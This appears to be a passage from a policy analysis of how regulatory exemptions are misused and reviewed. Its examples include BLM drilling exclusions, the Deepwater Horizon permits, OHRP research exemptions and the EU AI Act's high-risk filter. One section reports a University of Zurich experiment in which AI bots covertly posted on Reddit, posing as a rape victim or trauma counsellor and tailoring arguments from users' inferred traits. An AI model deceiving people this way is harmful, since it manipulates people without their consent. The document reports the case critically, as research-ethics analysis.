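Companies can also sue when an agency makes an exemption harder to use. After GAO criticised how the Bureau of Land Management used the oil and gas exclusions that Congress created in 2005, the bureau restricted their use, and companies sued.

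The bureau had loosened its practice in a September 2005 memo, which told field offices that they had to use the new exclusions and needn't check for extraordinary circumstances. It gave the public no notice or chance to comment, as its deputy director later acknowledged (Pool (2011), in *Impact of Energy Policy Act of 2005*). In 2008 three conservation groups sued over 30 gas wells in Utah that the bureau had approved on this basis. The bureau settled and promised to start checking for extraordinary circumstances.

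It kept the promise with another memo, in May 2010, which made three changes:

- Staff had to check every use of the exclusions for extraordinary circumstances.
- They could exempt a new well at an existing drilling site only if an earlier environmental document had adequately analysed that site.
- They could no longer exempt a well in a developed field on the strength of a broad land-use plan alone.

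The Western Energy Alliance, an industry group, sued. The government replied that the group couldn't show an injury without a specific drilling proposal, and that nobody had proved the new checks would cost more. But three member companies swore that they planned to apply for permits on particular leases, and the bureau's own Utah director had predicted that staff would process fewer applications. The judge called the expected injuries "general and debatable" but accepted them as sufficient.

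In *Western Energy Alliance v. Salazar* (2011), the US District Court for the District of Wyoming mainly had to decide whether the 2010 memo was an interpretive or a legislative rule. An agency can issue an interpretive rule, which explains what a statute already means, without consulting anyone. Before issuing a legislative rule, which changes people's rights or duties, it must publish a proposal and take comments. The court decided that the memo was legislative because it bound the bureau's staff and reversed their previous practice, and because the court could see "no path" from the statute to the new conditions.

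The court blocked the three changes nationwide, along with similar ones at the Forest Service, without deciding whether they were good policy or whether the statute allowed them. In April 2012 the Bureau of Land Management told field offices in *Rescinding Washington Office Instruction Memorandum 2010-118* (2012) that they "will not" conduct a review for extraordinary circumstances under these exclusions. This removed the override again, two and a half years after GAO's audit had exposed real problems.

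The ruling is open to criticism. Congress had written that the exclusions create a "rebuttable presumption", which suggests that somebody must be able to rebut it, and a check for extraordinary circumstances is an obvious way to do so. Like the 2010 memo, the 2005 memo bound staff and went out without public comment, so if the 2010 memo needed a formal rulemaking, the 2005 one arguably did too. No court ruled on that, because the bureau settled the case that might have raised it.

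Although the law doesn't officially favour loosening exemptions, in practice loosening one by memo is likely to be easier than tightening one. A company that loses an exemption faces a cost on every permit and can afford a lawyer. People harmed when an agency drops a check may not know about it, and each has to prove a connection to a particular site. A regulator that expects to correct its exemptions later would do well to include the power to tighten them in the original rule.

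The European Commission could face a similar argument. In its draft guidelines, it tells providers to read the Article 6(3) conditions narrowly, and a provider could object that the guidelines add restrictions that aren't in the AI Act.

### Research

OHRP has the final say over exemptions on HHS's behalf, and it can overrule a university long after a study has begun, as it did with the Michigan intensive-care checklist study.

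OHRP normally begins by asking the institution to investigate and respond. If it finds a violation, it usually requires a plan to fix the problem. It can't impose fines. Its strongest sanction is to restrict or suspend the institution's "assurance", a written commitment to follow the Common Rule, without which a university can't receive HHS money for research on people. It can also recommend that HHS bar an institution or investigator from funding.

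In July 2001 OHRP suspended almost all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins for several days, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study that an IRB had reviewed. A suspension on this scale would be far out of proportion to a wrongly exempted survey, so the realistic penalty for most wrongful exemptions is a critical letter and some extra training. That still matters to a university that cares about its reputation, and the threat of something worse helps explain why so many institutions review studies they could exempt.

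Participants can complain to OHRP, but it doesn't have to investigate and can't award them compensation. The Common Rule doesn't give them a right to sue, and federal courts have generally refused to infer one. Participants therefore have to rely on state law, for example by claiming that the researcher was negligent. *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001) concerned children who lived in houses with lead paint during a study. Maryland's highest court held that researchers can owe participants a legal duty of care and that federal research rules can help create that duty, though not every state's courts would agree.

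In research, a wrongful exemption alone is rarely enough to win a lawsuit. Suppose a researcher records employees' names alongside their drug use, wrongly treats the survey as exempt and then leaves the file on a train. An employee who loses a job as a result can sue over the lost file, but the exemption matters only if the employee can show that a reviewer would have required safeguards that prevented the loss. The employee may not know whom to contact, because the Common Rule's requirement to tell participants where to ask about their rights doesn't normally apply to exempt studies.

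### Article 80 of the AI Act

Article 80 sets out what a market surveillance authority must do when a provider has wrongly classified a system as not high-risk.

1. The authority needs "sufficient reason" to think that the system is really high-risk. It can look for reasons in the EU register.
2. It evaluates the classification against the four conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines.
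3. If the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and correct the problem by a deadline. If people use the system in other countries, it also informs the Commission and the other member states.
4. The provider must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU, not just those in the country that investigated.
5. If the provider misses the deadline, it faces a fine, and the authority can restrict the product or take it off the market.
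6. If the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements, the provider faces a fine whether or not it then complies.

The authority evaluates whether the system was classified correctly, so it doesn't have to prove that the system hurt anyone. This is an advantage over an American lawsuit, in which the challenger must show an injury before a judge will consider the exemption.

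Article 80 will have limited reach at first. Under the July 2026 amendments, a high-risk system already on the market before 2 December 2027 generally stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. A company that starts selling a CV-ranking tool to private employers in November 2027 would therefore have no need to misclassify it to avoid the rules.

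### How large the fines are

Article 99 caps fines at either a fixed amount or a share of worldwide annual turnover. The higher of the two applies to large companies, and the lower applies to small and medium-sized ones. In July 2026, the European Union extended the lower cap to slightly larger companies, except for prohibited practices. A provider that misclassifies a high-risk system has failed to meet its duties for high-risk systems, so the middle row of the table should apply.

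| Breach | Limits in Article 99 | Maximum for a firm with €2 billion turnover | Maximum for a small firm with €10 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €700,000 |
| High-risk duties | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €300,000 |
| Misleading an authority that asks for information | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €100,000 |

Providers that use the filter must write an assessment and register the exempt system, but Article 99 doesn't list breaches of these duties under its middle tier of fines. Each member state sets its own penalties for them. A provider that never registers might therefore face a serious fine in one country and a warning in another.

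### Honest mistakes and deliberate avoidance

Suppose a company registers a hiring tool as performing a "preparatory task", and an authority finds that it ranks applicants. Under Article 80, the company can avoid a fine by fixing the tool by the deadline if it misunderstood the condition, but it faces a fine at once if it chose the label to escape the rules. The product, the register entry and the harm to applicants could be identical in both cases.

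An authority can prove that the classification was wrong by testing the tool, but proving the motive takes evidence from inside the company. This could be an email proposing that staff call the ranking "organising" to stay off the high-risk list, earlier drafts of the assessment, or an employee willing to talk. A rejected applicant has access to none of this. The company can produce a carefully written assessment that cites the nearest example in the Commission's guidelines, and vaguer guidelines make it more believable that the company made an honest mistake.

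A careless provider, such as one that never read the guidelines, hasn't necessarily tried to avoid the rules, so under Article 80 it would probably get the same chance to correct its mistake as a careful one. An authority could still try to fine it under Article 99, which isn't limited to deliberate breaches and lists negligence among the factors that affect a fine. It is unclear whether Article 80 rules this out.

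The need to prove intent weakens deterrence considerably. In the earlier example, a provider saves €100,000 by wrongly claiming the filter and has a 5% chance of being caught by an audit. If the authority can prove intent in only one in four cases, the chance of a fine drops to 1.25%. Even if a caught provider must also do the work it avoided, the fine would have to exceed €7.6 million to make cheating unprofitable, but the maximum for the small firm in the table is €300,000.

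Factual questions like those in the American wizard would narrow the gap, because a provider that falsely denies ranking people can't easily blame the vagueness of "preparatory". If it gives that false answer to an authority that requested the information, it also risks the separate fine for misleading information, which doesn't require proof of why it chose the filter.

### The AI Office and complaints

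The July 2026 amendments give some of these cases to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. It alone supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both, as well as AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. For example, the AI Office would decide whether the filter applies to a hiring tool if the company selling it also developed the underlying large language model, but a national authority would decide if a start-up built the same tool on another company's model.

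The AI Office can investigate why a provider chose a classification by entering business premises, copying records, questioning staff and ordering the company to give it access to a system and explain how the system works. It can also fine the companies it supervises for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, including those not listed in Article 99, such as the duty to register. If a company doesn't cooperate, the Office can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, or €10 million a day, the penalty could reach €500,000 for each day of delay.

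Anyone can prompt an investigation by complaining under Article 85 to a national authority or, for the systems it supervises, to the AI Office. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the complainant has no right to a decision under the article. By contrast, EU data protection law lets people go to court if a regulator ignores their complaint for three months.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision that significantly affects them relies on a listed high-risk system. An employer that believes its hiring tool is exempt will see no reason to explain its decisions. A rejected applicant would then have to persuade an authority that the tool is high-risk without the explanation that might have shown that it is.

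## Reviewing exemptions as activities and technology change

An official can apply an exemption exactly as intended and still exempt a dangerous project from review, because the activity has changed since the exemption was written. The best-documented example is the exemption of the well that leaked in the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Courts and regulators mostly deal with misapplied exemptions.

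### The Macondo well

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig leased to BP, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Its crew had been temporarily closing off the Macondo exploratory well, in 4,992 feet of water. Eleven people died. *The 2010 Oil Spill* (Alexander, 2011), a report for Congress, estimates that 4.1 million barrels of oil entered the Gulf before engineers capped the well in mid-July.

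The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling for the Department of the Interior, had approved BP's exploration plan a year earlier under a categorical exclusion. It used a second exclusion for the drilling permits, and approved the last permit on the day BP applied for it, five days before the explosion. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010) dates the two exclusions to 1981 and 1986. Alexander traces the one for exploration plans to 1978, but on either account it was more than 20 years old when MMS applied it to BP's plan.

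Offshore drilling had moved into deeper water in that time. By 1986 companies had drilled at least 330 wells in more than 1,000 feet of water, and by 2010 they had drilled 3,754. According to Alexander, drilling at 3,000 to 5,000 feet began only in the late 1990s.

The drafters had partly foreseen this. Their exclusion for exploration plans didn't cover facilities in "relatively untested deepwater" or those using "new or unusual technology". But they didn't specify a depth or a date, and every well that went smoothly made deep water seem better tested. By 2009 an official could reasonably have thought that drilling there was routine, even though stopping a blowout there was not.

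### What the earlier reviews assumed

MMS had studied oil spills several times before it approved BP's plan.

| Date | Review | What MMS assumed or concluded about spills |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | Environmental assessment of deepwater drilling in the Gulf | An undersea release was very unlikely, but stopping a blowout could take up to 120 days |
| April 2007 | Impact statement for the national leasing programme | A large platform spill would be about 1,500 barrels |
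| April 2007 | Impact statement for 11 lease sales in the Gulf | The most likely large spill would be 4,600 barrels |
| October 2007 | Environmental assessment of the sale that included BP's site | No new significant effects |
| Spring 2009 | Exclusion reviews for BP's plan | No spill analysis, because earlier reviews had covered the subject |

BP's plan gave a worst case of 162,000 barrels a day, so a single day's leak could have been 35 times the size of the spill that MMS had modelled. Another part of MMS compared BP's figure with the company's stated clean-up capacity, but the environmental documents never included the figure.

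MMS based its estimates on past spills in US waters. Its estimate of the probability of a spill therefore left out Ixtoc I, a Mexican well that blew out in 1979 and leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months, even though MMS discussed that spill's effects on wildlife. Alexander also found that MMS had put the chance of at least one spill above 10,000 barrels over 40 years at more than 99%, but modelled no spill larger than 4,600 barrels.

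Courts had allowed MMS to be vague about spills when it sold leases because they expected it to look more closely once a company was ready to drill. For Macondo, its review instead became lighter as drilling approached.

One possible reason is that the law gave MMS only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan. The Council on Environmental Quality accepted that the deadline could prevent a fuller review. But MMS wrote environmental assessments for exploration plans outside the western and central Gulf, so the deadline can't be the whole explanation. The council also suggested that MMS could wait until an application was complete before starting the 30 days.

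### The council's recommendations

The council published its report in August 2010. It didn't judge whether MMS's analyses had been adequate, and it was mindful of the lawsuits over the spill. It did find that MMS had no good way of carrying spill information from the early reviews into its later decisions. It made seven recommendations:

- Review individual deepwater projects carefully, with information about the site where appropriate.
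- Keep track of the precautions that earlier reviews relied on.
- Carry data forward from one review to the next, and make the analyses public.
- Analyse catastrophic spills even if they are unlikely.
- Reconsider the exclusions for offshore exploration and development.
- Keep asking Congress to remove the 30-day limit.
- Consider updating existing analyses in light of the spill.

The government acted on the fifth recommendation the same day. The Department of the Interior's *Categorical Exclusions for Gulf Offshore Activity to be Limited* (2010) restricted offshore exclusions to activities with limited environmental risk while officials reviewed the exclusions. The head of the agency that had replaced MMS told staff not to use exclusions for deepwater drilling like the Deepwater Horizon's.

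Nobody can know whether a fuller review would have prevented the blowout. An environmental assessment would have covered what a spill might do to the Gulf, but it might never have covered the design of the well. MMS had already written two full impact statements that assumed small spills, and another document with the same assumption would probably have reached the same conclusion. Even an accurate assessment wouldn't have obliged MMS to refuse permission.

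A fuller review might more plausibly have improved the response to the spill. If officials had multiplied BP's 162,000 barrels a day by their own estimate of 120 days, they would have had to plan for a spill of nearly 20 million barrels. That would have been a good reason to question whether BP could clean it up.

Alexander concluded that MMS appeared to have followed its own procedure, provided that no override applied, and no court had ruled on the exclusion. If she is right, the fault was in the category itself, and better training or stricter audits would have done little.

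### Seven-year reviews and the 2026 guidance

Later in 2010 the council advised agencies to review every exclusion at least once every seven years, starting with the oldest or potentially most harmful. In guidance published in the Federal Register (2010), it cited the deepwater exclusions as a warning that new technology can change an activity's risks. If an agency found significant effects occurring "with some regularity", it was to consider deleting the exclusion, narrowing it or adding overrides. Some people had asked the council to exempt existing exclusions, but it refused, and Legal Planet's *CEQ finalizes guidance for categorical exclusions* (2010) approved of that decision.

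On a seven-year schedule, MMS would have reviewed an exclusion from 1986 in 1993, 2000 and 2007. The 2000 review would have come just after MMS estimated that a deepwater blowout could last 120 days, and the 2007 review would have come two years before BP's plan.

But the schedule was only advice, and an exclusion remained valid even if the agency missed a review. The council sensibly wanted to keep staff shortages from holding up thousands of harmless repairs, but this also meant that an agency lost nothing by leaving an old exclusion unreviewed. The Forest Service's 1992 exclusion for thinning timber was still in use when a judge set it aside in 2026.

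The Council on Environmental Quality replaced this guidance in April 2026. The new sections on revising and removing exclusions don't set an interval for review. They give three examples of reasons to remove an exclusion: the agency no longer uses it, the agency has lost its authority over the activity, or the activity no longer counts as a major federal action. None of them is a finding that the activity does harm. An agency can still remove an exclusion for that reason, but the guidance no longer prompts agencies to check for harm.

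The rule on borrowed exclusions makes this omission more serious. Suppose five agencies have adopted another agency's exclusion for small pipelines, and that agency withdraws it after three bad leaks. Each of the five can keep using the exclusion if it judges that the original rationale still holds. That would be sensible if the first agency had withdrawn the exclusion only because it no longer built pipelines. After three leaks, the borrowers ought to reconsider, but the first agency's public explanation can be brief, and the passage on borrowing contains no instruction to alert them.

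Regular reviews would not cost much. There are just over 2,000 exclusions, so a seven-year cycle means about 290 reviews a year. At two weeks each, they would occupy about 13 full-time staff across the government. Exclusions for buying office supplies would need far less than two weeks, which would leave more time for the risky ones.

### When an exempt study changes

An exempt case can change much faster than a category. HHS advises investigators to consult their institution whenever they are unsure whether a planned change would end a study's exemption. It also wants whoever makes that decision to have enough information to decide correctly.

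This advice works for investigators who notice that a change might matter. An investigator who adds a cheek swab to a survey will probably realise that it is a new procedure, but one who rewrites a chatbot's instructions to make it more persuasive may consider this ordinary software development, even though it could make a benign intervention harmful.

### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

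A dispute over a Swiss study shows how hard it can be to tell later what reviewers agreed to. In April 2024 a researcher at the University of Zurich submitted four planned studies, including one that would use AI bots on Reddit, to a faculty ethics committee. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended telling participants as much as possible and obeying Reddit's rules. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that the university told the outlet the committee's decisions were not legally binding.

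The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The bots posted in r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Some posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. To personalise some of the arguments, another AI model inferred users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The bots broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI, and the researchers told nobody there about the experiment until they had finished.

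In a post reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the forum's moderators allege that the committee had authorised "values based arguments" and that the researchers later switched to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

Neither the university nor the researchers appear to have confirmed the moderators' account, and the other evidence is mixed. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the application covered "value-based political discourse", which fits that account but is too general to rule out personalisation. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers' preregistration, a plan filed in advance, already included the use of personal information. If so, they planned the personalisation from the start, but they may still not have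 shown that plan to the committee.

The university describes a different change. It told Swissinfo that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, and that the researchers alone were therefore responsible. That is hard to reconcile with the moderators' account. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that they were told the principal investigator had received a formal warning. A committee had reviewed a university employee's plan, which by the university's account a former employee then carried out.

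People also disagree about the study's risks. The university described them as minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category.

Later evidence suggests that covert persuasion by AI may be weaker than many people feared. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, the chatbot had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation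 shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The comparison with Reddit is loose, because people on that forum had asked for counterarguments. A small average effect also doesn't resolve the complaint about deception, or help someone who confided in a fake trauma counsellor. But the small effect shows why a review should be able to relax a rule as well as tighten it.

The Reddit experiment wasn't exempt and, like Facebook's, wouldn't have qualified as a benign intervention under the Common Rule. An exempt study could face the same dispute over whether a change requires a new decision, with even fewer records to settle it. An institution could avoid most of this dispute by listing the changes that require a new decision when it grants an exemption. For an AI study, these might include using new personal data, giving the bot a false identity or recruiting a different group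 of people.

### When an exempt AI system changes

The AI Act deals with changes mainly through a system's intended purpose. If a provider or a customer turns a tool that formats CVs into one that ranks applicants, the tool loses its exemption because it no longer meets any of the four conditions.

The Act also defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after such a change. The definition doesn't help much with exempt systems, because they never had a conformity assessment to compare the change with.

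Suppose a provider sells an exempt CV formatter in 2028 and replaces its language model a year later. The new model adds a short introduction to each CV and describes some applicants as "outstanding". The provider still intends the product only to format CVs, and its advertising hasn't changed. But recruiters now read an evaluation before the CV, which is the kind of influence the exemption is supposed to rule out.

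The Act sets no date for repeating the provider's written assessment. The provider must keep its entry in the EU database up to date, but it could believe the purpose and condition listed there are still correct. It may not discover that the exemption is in doubt unless it tests the new model's output.

### What should trigger a new look

Regulators could require providers to re-examine an exemption after a set period or a specified event, and could apply the same triggers to the categories themselves. The table compares five options.

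| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed review date | Easy to plan and check | May come years after the change |
| Expiry unless renewed | Ends the exemption if nobody defends it | Harmless exemptions can lapse, and renewal can become automatic |
| Number of incidents | Responds to real harm | Comes after the harm, and depends on reporting |
| Change in capability | Responds to the source of new risks | Needs an agreed way to measure capability |
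| Model update | Catches changes in individual products | Most updates are harmless |

Fixed review dates suit footpaths better than software, which changes faster. Suppose regulators had started a seven-year cycle in April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act, with the first review due in April 2028. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the final Act of 2024 devoted a chapter to such models, and by May 2026 the Commission had to explain in draft guidelines how to classify AI agents. All of this happened within the first five and a half years of the cycle, before the first review would have been due.

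If a category becomes unsafe at a random point in a seven-year review cycle, the next review is on average three and a half years away. Suppose the category covers 10,000 new cases a year and a change in technology makes 2% of them harmful. On average, 700 harmful cases would then be exempted before the next review, compared with 100 under yearly reviews. Article 112 of the AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires a yearly check of whether the high-risk list needs amending, but that check doesn't cover the four conditions for exemption.

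Under the council's 2010 advice, an exclusion survived a missed review, whereas an exemption with an expiry date ends unless someone makes the case for keeping it. Utah, for example, granted its AI prescribing pilot relief from state rules for only twelve months. An expiry date could also spare a regulator the kind of lawsuit that the Bureau of Land Management lost when it tried to tighten its drilling exclusions, because companies would know from the start that the exemption was temporary. However, officials with hundreds of renewals to process may approve them all without reading them. Requiring new evidence for each renewal would help, but it would be worth the work only for categories where harm is sufficiently plausible.

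**Incident counts** are least useful for rare disasters. The US Minerals Management Service wrote in 2000 that the Gulf's deepwater areas had never had a major blowout, and counted 901 deepwater wells started between 1971 and 1995. If the true rate was one disaster per 3,000 wells, there was a 74% chance of no disaster in the first 901 wells, but a 71% chance of at least one in the 3,754 drilled by 2010. A regulator waiting for an incident would probably have seen nothing wrong until a disaster happened. A regulator of exempt AI systems would also have fewer incidents to count, because providers of those systems don't have to report serious incidents.

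**Capability** triggers most closely address what went wrong in the Gulf. The phrase "relatively untested deepwater" was an early attempt at one, but it failed partly because nobody had defined it. A regulator could instead write "more than 1,000 feet" and require a new study before the exclusion covered anything deeper. AI has no equally simple measure, but a regulator could choose a few abilities that matter to a category. For tools that prepare documents, it could check whether the models providers commonly use can now produce convincing assessments of people without specific training. If they can, the regulator should re-examine the category, even if no provider has yet misused the ability.

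Model updates happen too often for a full reassessment each time. A provider that updates its product every month and spends two days on each assessment would use 24 working days a year. A short automatic test would catch many problems in much less time. The provider of the CV formatter could keep 200 sample CVs, run them through each new version and look for any scores, rankings or opinions. If the new model added an opinion to 2% of CVs, the test would have a 98% chance of finding at least one example. If it added one to only 1 in 1,000, the chance would be 18%, so the provider would also need to check some real output later.

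The provider might not know about every update, because another company may supply the model and change it without notice. The provider could ask that company for a fixed version, or run the test every week regardless of announced changes.

A sensible arrangement for AI would probably have each category expire after two or three years and test each product automatically. The test would catch a formatter that had started adding praise for applicants, and the expiry would require regulators to check whether the four conditions still describe harmless tasks. Regulators would also need the power to act before a category expires, since a new kind of model could appear a month after a renewal.
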